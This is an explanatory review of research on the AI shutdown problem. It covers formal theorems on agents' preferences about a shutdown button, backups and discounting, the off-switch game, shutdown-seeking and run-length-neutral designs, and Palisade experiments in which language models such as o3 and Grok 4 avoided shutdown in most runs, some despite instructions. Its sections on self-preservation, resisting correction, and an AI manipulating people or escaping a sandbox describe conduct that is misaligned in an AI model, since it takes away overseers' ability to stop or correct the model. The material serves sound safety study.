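### Preferences about a shutdown button

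In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley models an agent that has already finished training and proves what it will do if it has certain preferences. This avoids the question of how likely different goals are. The agent has preferences instead of a reward function. It has preferences between trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. The probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs.

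Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. It believes the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. If the agent prefers the future in which nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent a press, because doing so raises its chance of getting that future from 50 to 90 per cent. If it prefers to be off, it will try to get people to press the button.

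Thornley's first theorem states that this holds for any agent that meets six conditions. The agent's preferences must be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Its preferences must not depend on which other options are available. It must think at least one step ahead. It must prefer a higher chance of something it likes better. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, shifting probability from one to the other must not matter to it. It must also be indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button. The theorem does not apply to MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, because MuZero has no information about an off switch and no way to interfere with one.

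The first theorem doesn't establish how often an agent would have a preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents often would. He imagines an agent that prefers to discover more facts. It could discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to the short life with 3. This kind of reasoning shows that the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so it prefers one life to the other in at least 30. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two options, but Thornley's own design for a shutdownable agent drops this assumption.

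Interfering with the button takes time and effort, so a slight preference might not make it worthwhile. Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 5 facts today and 10 tomorrow than 6 today and 7 tomorrow, and would rather discover 6 today and 7 tomorrow than 6 today and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers 5 today and 10 tomorrow to 6 today and a shutdown, so it would give up one fact today to avoid being off tomorrow. Patience makes an agent more useful, so developers may have to accept a less useful agent to get one that will give up less to avoid shutdown.

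Thorstad accepts the proof of the first theorem but argues that the theorem leaves out the most important event, a request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat disgusting things off the pavement but prefers to drop them when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once asked, and the theorem doesn't describe this second preference.

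A request can change an agent's choice by giving it information. Suppose an agent's plan will achieve 100 points unless it causes a disaster, which counts as −1,000, and the agent thinks the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent. Carrying on is then worth 89, against 0 for shutting down. If its operators urgently ask it to stop, it may conclude that they have noticed something it missed and raise its estimate to 20 per cent. Carrying on would then be worth −120, so the agent would rather shut down, even if it doesn't value obedience. An agent that does value people's wishes would also violate Thornley's sixth condition, because it would not be indifferent to having defied a request.

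This depends on the agent counting the disaster as bad. If its goal gives no weight to what its operators are worried about, it learns from the request only that they are about to press the button, which is a reason to act faster. Thornley also doubts that developers could make an agent's aversion to manipulating the button general and strong enough to rely on. Thorstad replies that they would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically asked it to stop. The dispute is therefore about how badly training might fail to instil concern for people, and the theorem assumes nothing about that.

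### Randomly chosen desires

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical than Turner or Thornley. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Those desires give each possible outcome a value. Before sampling, every outcome has the same expected value, high and low values are equally likely, and one outcome's value gives no information about another's. Gallow then asks what Sia would probably choose.

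In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to go on living and the other is to die. With more options the odds can become uneven, but Gallow proves that each of three options has at least a 25 per cent chance of being the best, and that this minimum halves with each further option. Under slightly stronger assumptions, Sia is a little more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason why this should favour survival. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

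The results are clearer when Sia makes a series of decisions. Suppose she can keep her present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her get whichever of two outcomes she values more, while changing them leaves only one possible outcome. Gallow shows that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If all the values come from the same distribution, the chance is two in three, because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she values most, and she gets two of them by keeping her desires.

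For the same reason, Sia tends to prefer options that leave her more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and the values she places on them come from the same distribution, today's is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits.

In some decisions, this matches Turner's result. If shutting down ended all of Sia's choices and staying on let her choose among nine outcomes, she would stay on nine times in ten. But Gallow argues that a preference for later choices is different from a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, a Sia with random desires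 is likely to play.

Gallow and Turner also represent the world differently. In Turner's model of the robot's house, "off" is one state with one reward, however the robot got there. Gallow argues that a real agent can care about how things happen, so being off after delivering the coffee and being off after breaking a vase are separate outcomes, each with its own value. This makes it harder to swap rewards between branches. He concludes that if Sia's desires are random, we should not expect the odds that she promotes her own survival to be better than even.

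Gallow's result undermines the claim that almost any goal leads to self-preservation in almost any situation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the agents companies build are likely to resist shutdown, because those agents often face decisions in which being shut down would leave them no further choices. Random desires are also a questionable model of trained ones. Gallow agrees it is fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but he sets the objection aside. An agent that wants to finish a week's work has a reason to stay on for the week, even if most possible desires would give it none.

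Gallow does confirm a bias toward preserving desires, and backups help least with that one. He writes that if Sia is likely to preserve her desires, she may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change them.

### When "off" is temporary

In these models, an agent that people will restart from a reliable backup can leave the "off" state and reach states that a permanent shutdown would have ruled out. How much better this is for the agent depends on how it weighs rewards over time.

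Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for as long as it runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total value of its rewards is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A permanent shutdown reduces this to 0. A ten-step pause followed by a perfect restart delays every reward by ten steps, which reduces the total to 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90.4. The table shows the effect of the same pause on agents with other discount factors, and on one that maximizes only its average reward over an unlimited future.

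| How the agent weighs time | Value without a pause | Value with a ten-step pause | Share lost | Share lost in a 100-step pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 | 65% | more than 99.9% |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | 9.6% | 63% |
| γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 990 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Long-run average | 1 per step | 1 per step | 0 | 0 |

More patient agents lose a smaller share of their value to a pause, but they lose more points. The ten-step pause takes 6.5 points from the least patient agent, 9.6 from the next and almost 10 from the third. If blocking the pause would take 8 points' worth of effort, the least patient agent would accept the pause and the other two would block it. This fits Thornley's finding that patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the button.

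The agent that maximises its long-run average loses nothing from a pause, because missing a finite number of steps doesn't change an average over infinitely many. The effort of blocking a pause doesn't change it either, so the agent is indifferent between accepting the pause and spending a thousand steps fighting it. This indifference depends on the agent being certain to be restarted. If there were a 5 per cent chance that nobody would ever restart it, its expected average would fall from 1 to 0.95, and it would have a reason to resist however much finite effort that took.

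In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, and the agent itself decides when to halt. A pause would not reduce its utility unless the world changed in the meantime, for example because somebody else used up resources it needed.

A stored model may have no set date for its return. Suppose the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is off and has a fixed chance of being restarted at each step. Its value while off is 90.8 if that chance is 10 per cent, 49.7 if it is 1 per cent, and only 9.0 if it is 0.1 per cent. The agent is certain to return eventually in all three cases, so for the agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, they are all as good as never stopping. But for an agent that discounts, a small chance of revival per step may be little better than deletion.

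A backup can also leave the number of goals that favour staying on unchanged. Suppose the robot with nine rooms discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step, earns *M* points per step in its best room and *R* while off, and takes no time to move between them. Staying on gains it (*M* − *R*) × 100 compared with shutting down for good, and (*M* − *R*) × 9.6 if a backup would turn the shutdown into a ten-step pause. Both gains are positive whenever *M* is greater than *R*, so nine out of ten reward functions still favour staying on, and the backup reduces only how much the robot gains by it.

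Thornley's first theorem assumes that manipulating the shutdown button has no drawbacks, so a preference of any size is enough to make an agent do it. If an agent slightly prefers uninterrupted work to a ten-minute pause, the theorem implies that it will reliably prevent the pause, even with a perfect backup. In practice, interfering has drawbacks, and a backup can reduce the gain from resisting until the drawbacks outweigh it. Without drawbacks, a backup would remove the motive to resist only if it made the agent exactly indifferent, which would be very hard to arrange.

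### Reward and the value of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study how an idealised agent would value death. They focus mainly on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI can't be built because no computer can carry out its calculations, but researchers use it as a mathematical model of very general intelligence.

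In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities of all possible percepts would ordinarily add up to 1, but for technical reasons AIXI's can add up to less. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, there is a 3 per cent chance that no percept will arrive and the agent will never act again. They prove that an agent that maximises reward treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, in which every reward is 0.

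Because death counts as zero reward, whether an agent avoids it can depend on the sign of its other rewards. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and the agent can earn more than zero, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and some action would certainly kill the agent, it takes that action. Changing the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 would therefore turn death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

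In most models, adding or subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change what the agent prefers. The agent that earns 1 point per step values living at 100 and dying at 0. If designers subtract 2 points from every reward, including the reward for being dead, life is worth −100 and death −200, so the agent still prefers to live. But if death stays at 0 because the agent receives no rewards after it dies, the agent prefers to die. Whether an agent has a self-preservation motive can therefore depend on where the designers set zero, a choice they may not have realized affects survival.

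A backup has the opposite effect on an agent with negative rewards. For the agent that loses 1 point per step, a ten-step pause raises its value from −100 to −90.4, but staying off would raise it to 0. So it prefers shutdown to running and has a reason to destroy its backup. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using such rewards as a safety measure, so that an AI would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a relatively safe way to die would be a significant design challenge. Keeping backups would make this harder, since the agent would have a reason to attack the archive too.

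Their definition of death also affects whether a pause counts as death. Their framework measures time in cycles of action and percept. If an operator stops the machine between an action and the next percept and restarts it a year later, no cycles have passed. The percept is simply the next step in the agent's history, so the agent hasn't died by this definition, and its later rewards aren't discounted for the year it was off. The earlier figure of 90.4 assumes instead that steps pass while the agent is off. A designer who wanted to give an agent less reason to avoid pauses might therefore prefer to discount by the agent's own steps instead of by calendar time. A pause could still reduce the agent's rewards if opportunities disappeared during it.

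AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can't learn from its own death, which is the only event that could prove the danger. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, even if the danger is real. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that a safe environment and one with a 10 per cent chance of death at each step are equally likely. After surviving 20 steps, it will give the dangerous environment a probability of only about 11 per cent.

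This result formalizes the biased evidence that a repeatedly restarted agent has about its operators. But AIXI's confidence applies only to risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues describe an environment where jumping off a cliff means certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it never becomes convinced that jumping is safe. Similarly, an agent that has blocked every shutdown would never have experienced being restored, so its doubts about backups could last indefinitely.

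### Copying an agent and deleting the original

The models so far have one agent that is either on or off. Orseau (2014), in *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, asks what an AI with unlimited computing power would choose if it could be copied. In his first thought experiment, the AI decides whether to let itself be copied to a second location, which he calls a slot. In the second, it makes the same choice knowing that one of the two copies will then be deleted.

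Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single agent with a single future, so Orseau uses a framework that allows several agents and futures. In the slides *The Multi-Slot Framework*, each slot holds one agent, the environment copies and deletes agents, and the agents don't interact. An agent that expects to be copied has to make predictions for more than one future self. Orseau finds that the agent's choices depend on what it believes its future will be, and that this belief depends on how the designers define its value function.

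A simplified calculation, which is not Orseau's, shows how much the definition can matter. If each running copy earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's value without copying is 100. In the second experiment, suppose both copies run for ten steps before the operator deletes the original.

| What the agent counts as its future | Both copies keep running | Original deleted after ten steps |
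|---|---|---|
| Only the original slot | 100 | 9.6 |
| One of the two copies, with equal chances | 100 | 54.8 |
| The average of whatever copies are running | 100 | 100 |
| The total of all copies | 200 | 109.6 |

All four agents have the same abilities, environment and reward per step. The one that follows the original slot resists deletion almost as strongly as if there were no copy. The one that averages reward across its copies is indifferent, as people who make the argument from backups would expect. The one that adds up the reward of all its copies welcomes even the second experiment, because it gains ten extra steps of reward while both copies exist. But it would gain far more by keeping both copies, and more still by making a third, so it would resist an operator who tried to delete the spare.

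Operators do something like the second experiment whenever they move a running program to a new server by starting a copy there and then deleting the original. An agent that counted only what happened in its original slot would therefore have a reason to block this routine maintenance.

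## Agents designed to accept shutdown

Researchers have proposed several ways to build a capable agent with no reason to resist shutdown. Such an agent would be a counterexample to the claim that every capable system has a self-preservation motive. It might be unsure what people want and treat a shutdown as information about their wishes, it might have shutdown as its goal, or it might have no preference about how long it runs. These designs change the agent's preferences, while a backup leaves them alone and reduces what the agent loses in a shutdown.

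### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to achieve whatever a human wants, though it doesn't know exactly what she wants. The robot has a plan that would be worth *U* to her. It can carry out the plan without letting her stop it, which gives her *U*, switch itself off, which gives her 0, or tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

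Suppose the robot might paint its owner's kitchen yellow. It believes there is a 70 per cent chance she would like this, which would be worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance she would hate it, which would be worth −10. Painting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot waits, and she knows what she wants, she will let it paint in the first case and switch it off in the second. Being switched off is worth 0, so waiting is worth 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 3 points on average by leaving the off switch working.

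In general, let π(*U*) be the probability that she lets a plan worth *U* go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she stops exactly those plans that would be bad for her. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. They compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

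The argument works only because the owner's choice depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning had a 50 per cent chance of disabling the robot while it waited, whatever colour it had chosen, waiting would be worth 2 and the robot would have a reason to start painting immediately. So this robot still has a self-preservation motive and will protect itself against accidents, but it has no reason to protect itself against an owner who knows what she wants.

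But suppose the owner sometimes chooses wrongly, with probability *e* whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7 − 10*e*, which is better than painting at once only if *e* is below 30 per cent. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that she would like yellow, painting at once would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10*e*, so it would defer only to an owner who was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A robot that was certain would bypass any owner who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

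The robot therefore has to remain uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off. But a robot that has lived with someone for ten years will have learned a lot about her preferences, and the better it knows them, the less it gains by waiting for her decision.

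*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that each observe only part of the situation, which gives the AI new reasons to disable its off switch. For example, a robot painting a wall might disable the switch because it knows the paint will dry to a paler shade and expects its owner to stop it when she sees the wet patch. The AI can always defer to the human if she observes everything it does, but simple attempts to encourage it to defer in other cases may backfire.

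Thorstad uses the reasoning of the off-switch game in his reply to Thornley's first theorem, and cites the philosopher Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) as an objection to it. Neth disputes that the robot in the game is guaranteed to allow shutdown. The proof assumes a robot that always values free information and expects the owner's choice to reveal what she really wants. Training might produce an agent that lacks either trait, and such an agent could disable its switch even if it were thoroughly uncertain about human preferences. *The Veto Variable* similarly limits the result to agents whose uncertainty is well founded and that correctly regard people as the source of their objective.

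A backup would make it easier for the robot to defer. Suppose that an owner who wrongly stops a good plan later realises her mistake, restores the robot and still gets 9 of the 10 points. For the robot that is 95 per cent sure, waiting is now worth 9.5 − 1.45*e*, so it can defer to an owner who is wrong up to about 34 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. The backup helps because the robot's goal is to serve the owner's interests, and a mistaken shutdown now harms her less. It doesn't reduce the harm when she mistakenly lets a bad plan go ahead.

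### Shutdown as the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would be useless if it could reach its own off switch, because it would press the switch at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* makes the same observation about Martin and colleagues' agent, which prefers death to negative rewards.

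Goldstein and Robinson therefore propose putting obstacles between the AI and its shutdown button. For example, its operators might lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it once the AI has done enough work. As long as the AI can't hack, working is its best way of getting shut down. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against people.

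They also think shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold. A shutdown goal also avoids a problem they call entrenchment. An AI that wants to make at least a thousand paper clips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting them and making more, using ever more resources. An AI that has shut down can't keep acting to make sure that it has.

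In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an AI the main goal of being shut down, and a useful secondary goal to pursue until it succeeds. The AI would run inside two sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what a program can reach. The outer one would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability that would worry the developers could get through it and reach an off button just outside. For instance, the developers could set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it visits. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then achieve its main goal in one step.

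Both papers discuss how this could go wrong. The AI might destroy much else in shutting itself down. Conitzer's example is blowing up the world. It might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make sure the attempt succeeds. It might also build other powerful AIs to check that it stays off, and these would still be running afterwards.

Another danger, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. People switch off machines that seem dangerous, so an AI whose goal is to be shut down has a reason to seem dangerous, or to be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks. They point out that people might stop an AI that tried to take power first, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. They also point out that people who noticed it trying to take power could simply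 let it shut down. That would end the immediate danger, but a company that regularly gave in would reward threats, and its next AI might learn to make them sooner. Conitzer suggests giving a manipulative AI an easier way out, since it could surely persuade someone to visit the website. He accepts that developers may not get all such judgements right.

People could also defeat the safeguard themselves. Conitzer worries that after the AI shuts itself down, its operators will turn it back on behind a stronger barrier and repeat this until it develops an ability that nobody anticipated. Or the AI might work for years without finding a way out, and find one only after people have come to depend on it.

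Backups make it harder to design an agent that accepts shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish between AIs that want to be shut down temporarily and those that want it permanently. An AI that expected to wake up again might first set up cyber defences to prevent anyone from permanently disabling it while it was off, especially if it also wanted to make paper clips. An AI that wanted to be off for good would have less reason to do this, but if a copy of it were stored, its shutdown might not be permanent. Goldstein and Robinson consider it particularly dangerous for an AI to regard all its copies, or all similar systems, as itself, because it might then try to destroy the world to make sure none survived.

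So far there is little experimental evidence for either the off-switch game or shutdown-seeking AI. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for agents that accept shutdown and names only three with experimental support, neither of these designs among them. The three are a learning algorithm that people can safely interrupt, a method of training agents to ignore the possibility of a shutdown request until one arrives, and the paper's own proposal.

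### No preference about run length

Thornley, Cullen and colleagues are testing a design that drops the assumption, made in Thornley's theorems, that an agent can compare any two options. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

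The agent would resist shutdown half the time if it could choose outright between a short run and a long one. In practice, though, an agent can usually change only the probabilities of each, and Thornley proves that under some further conditions it will never give up anything to do so.

Suppose an agent cares only about paper clips and makes 100 a day. If it does nothing, there is a 90 per cent chance that people will shut it down after one day and a 10 per cent chance that they will shut it down after two. It could reverse these probabilities by resisting, but that would reduce the first day's output by 10 clips. An ordinary maximiser would resist, because resisting raises its expected output from 110 clips to 180. The agent in Thornley's design compares the options separately for each run length. If it runs for one day, resisting gives it 90 clips instead of 100, and if it runs for two,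 it gets 190 instead of 200. Resisting is worse in both cases, so the agent accepts the shutdown.

The proposal appeals to people who expect training to go wrong because an agent with a useless goal, such as making paper clips, can still accept shutdown. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, has to care about what people want. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the paper by Cullen and colleagues, describes the design as a failsafe in case of misalignment. It would be a poor failsafe if it were as hard to train as good goals. Thornley expects it to be easier because trainers can directly observe how long a run lasts, but this is still a hypothesis.

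Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried the training method on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent collects coins until a timer runs out, and can lengthen its run by moving onto a button. It plays the same board many times and can't remember its earlier runs. For collecting a coin worth *c*, it receives the reward

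λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so the second factor isn't higher for long runs just because they offer more coins. The first factor penalises repeating the same run length. In it, *i* is the current run's number in the sequence, *a* is how many earlier runs had the same length, *k* is how many lengths are available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

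With two possible lengths and λ at 0.9, an agent that collects everything available gets a reward of 1 on its first run. On its second, it gets about 0.95 if it repeats that length and about 1.05 if it switches. Over 32 runs, it would get a total of about 16 by always choosing the same length and about 33 by choosing at random. It can't alternate, because it doesn't know what it did last time. Thornley and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises this reward chooses as randomly as possible between lengths and collects as much as possible in each.

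Neutrality and usefulness are measured separately. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

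Cullen and colleagues extended the test to neural networks, training agents on 976 boards and testing them on 200 with unfamiliar layouts. With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, whereas agents with an ordinary coin reward scored close to 0. An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75, so these agents were still some way from indifferent. They also scored about 0.74 for usefulness, 11 and 18 per cent higher than the ordinary agents trained with the same two algorithms. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomness kept the agents from memorising the training boards.

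*Towards shutdownable agents* also describes training two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between runs of different lengths. The models were then tested on a kind of choice they had not seen in training. As in the paper-clip agent's case, giving something up to influence the time of shutdown would raise the expected score but lower the score for each run length.

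| Result | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is the best evidence so far that training can weaken the motive. The models learned to choose at random and, as Thornley's theory predicts, became less willing to give up score for a longer run. But the average chance that they would do so remained far above zero. The models were also choosing between labelled options in a text, with no real shutdown at stake. Llama generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every run length.

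Thorstad objects that the design reduces performance. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and lets it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time. If the first coin is worth 2 and the second 4, the ordinary agent collects 6 and the neutral one 4 on average. If the second coin is worth 400, they collect 402 and 202. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because it collects everything available in whichever run it chooses. Thorstad compares this to the reasoning of someone who argues that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

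Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins would match the ordinary sense of usefulness better than their measure does. But an agent that did well by that standard would have to prefer longer runs, and they argue that such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense. Outside the gridworld, a neutral agent should act roughly like a person who is certain that she can't affect when she will die. She might still save for retirement, because she could live that long. *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves an experimental test of this argument to future work.

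The loss matters less if people decide how long the agent runs, since an operator who wants the second coin can leave the agent on. Thorstad's objection is more serious for jobs in which the agent has to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral version of Fisher's vacuum cleaner would not give up cleaning time to recharge.

### Which shutdowns each approach covers

Changing an agent's preferences can remove its motive to avoid shutdown when the prospect of restoration doesn't. Conitzer cites experiments in which curious agents learned to avoid dying in video games, even though death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar. A more reliable restart would not have changed their behaviour, since they were already certain to restart, but a different reward might have.

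The table shows how an agent of each design would respond if training fully succeeded, and what a backup does for an ordinary agent with its own goal.

| Shutdown | Ordinary agent with a backup | Unsure what people want | Wants to be off for good | No preference about run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine pause | Has almost no reason to resist | Accepts if it trusts the operator's judgement | Accepts, but has a reason to prevent the restart | Accepts if the pause counts as the end of a run |
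| Retirement with weights stored | Has a reason to resist unless it expects someone to run the copy | Accepts on the same condition | Accepts, but has a reason to destroy the copy | Accepts if resisting would cost it anything |
| Deletion of every copy | Has as much reason to resist as without a backup | Accepts on the same condition | Welcomes it | Accepts if resisting would cost it anything |
| Retraining | Has a reason to resist unless someone will run the old copy | Accepts if it expects to serve people better afterwards | May resist, since its new goal might keep it running | May resist unless people shut it down first |

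A robot that aims to do what people want, but is uncertain what that is, has the best reason to accept retraining. People's decision to retrain it is evidence that it has misunderstood them. *The Veto Variable* notes that such an agent has an instrumental reason to preserve people's ability to correct it. This depends on the robot trusting their judgement more than its own.

Backups can't remove the motive to avoid permanent deletion, but neutrality about run length can, because deletion is one way for a run to end. Neutrality doesn't directly cover retraining. Suppose the paper-clip agent could run for a hundred days and either keep its present goal throughout or be given a new one on the tenth day. Both runs are the same length, so the agent can prefer the first and may give something up to protect its goal. Operators could avoid this by shutting the agent down and then retraining the stored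 weights, but only if the agent treats the shutdown as the end of its run, regardless of what happens to its weights later.

A promise of restoration could cause the same problem. If the agent believes that its run continues after a restart, then a hundred days with a ten-day gap and a hundred days without one are again the same length, and it will prefer the run without the gap. It could then have a reason to resist a pause that it would have accepted if it had believed the shutdown was final. By the earlier loss calculation, that reason would be weak for a short pause and stronger for one that outlasted a deadline. Designers who want both safeguards would have to train the agent to treat every shutdown as the end of a run, even when it expects to be restored.

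Another gap is that the agent could make copies of itself. A reply posted with *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that neutrality alone doesn't stop an agent from creating others to work for it, if they would help it in runs of every length. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that people would probably notice them because the agent would not give anything up to hide them in order to outlast a shutdown. Helpers that did resist shutdown would be harder to make, because the agent would probably have to train them and, as Salib argues, could not be sure of their goals.

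## Shutdown experiments with language models

Training for neutrality about run length is still experimental, and people already use language models that have not had it. Researchers have tested what these models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work, or when they learn that another system will replace them. Some models resisted in most runs, while others rarely did. The rates depend so heavily on the wording of the instructions that researchers disagree about whether the resistance comes from a motive to keep running, a habit of finishing tasks, or confusion.

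### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the most widely discussed test. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to request them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut down the machine it was working on. A model that made the request anyway would leave the task unfinished. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems.

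Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction about how to treat it. When the user's message asked the model to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent only when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

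In Palisade's first trials, in May 2025, the Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time, according to Chin. In the same trials, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it and in 7 of 100 with one. Chin also mentions a Palisade test with a robot in December 2025. Instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the robot's resistance but did not eliminate it.

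The models Palisade tested also resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message, and one might expect a model to take instructions there more seriously. BlueDot Impact, which supports short projects in AI safety, notes this result in an account of a one-week attempt to repeat the experiment on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In that attempt, the system prompt told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and the model resisted in 15 of 100 runs. Palisade found resistance in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs with the same model and condition, though the two margins of error overlap.

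Published figures for how often Grok 4 resists shutdown differ widely. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that telling the model to allow shutdown raised its resistance rate from 93 to 97 per cent. When the model was told that shutdown came before everything else, it still resisted about 90 per cent of the time according to Chin, but 2 per cent according to Thorstad. The position of the instruction probably explains much of this difference, since Thorstad's figures begin with a request in the user's message. If so, moving a similar request changed Grok 4's rate by about 25 percentage points, which doesn't look like the effect of a steady wish to keep running.

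### Telling a model that it will never run again

Palisade also told some models "You will never run again", a condition that bears directly on backups. Futurism highlights this phrase as one that seemed to trigger disobedience, and Chin reports that Palisade saw more resistance with it and described this as survival behaviour.

The phrase rules out restoration, whereas the ordinary warning mentions only that the machine will shut down. If models given the ordinary warning assume that someone will probably start them again, the argument from backups predicts the increase, because a permanent shutdown is worse than a temporary one.

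But the phrase changes more than the chance of restoration. It is dramatic, and a model that imitates stories about doomed machines might respond to the drama. The phrase could also imply that the model will have no later chance to submit its answers, in which case the model may be resisting in order to finish the task. Palisade's comparison doesn't include a reassuring message, such as one saying that the machine will restart in five minutes with all the work saved. So the result suggests that removing the prospect of restoration can increase resistance, but not that offering it would reduce resistance.

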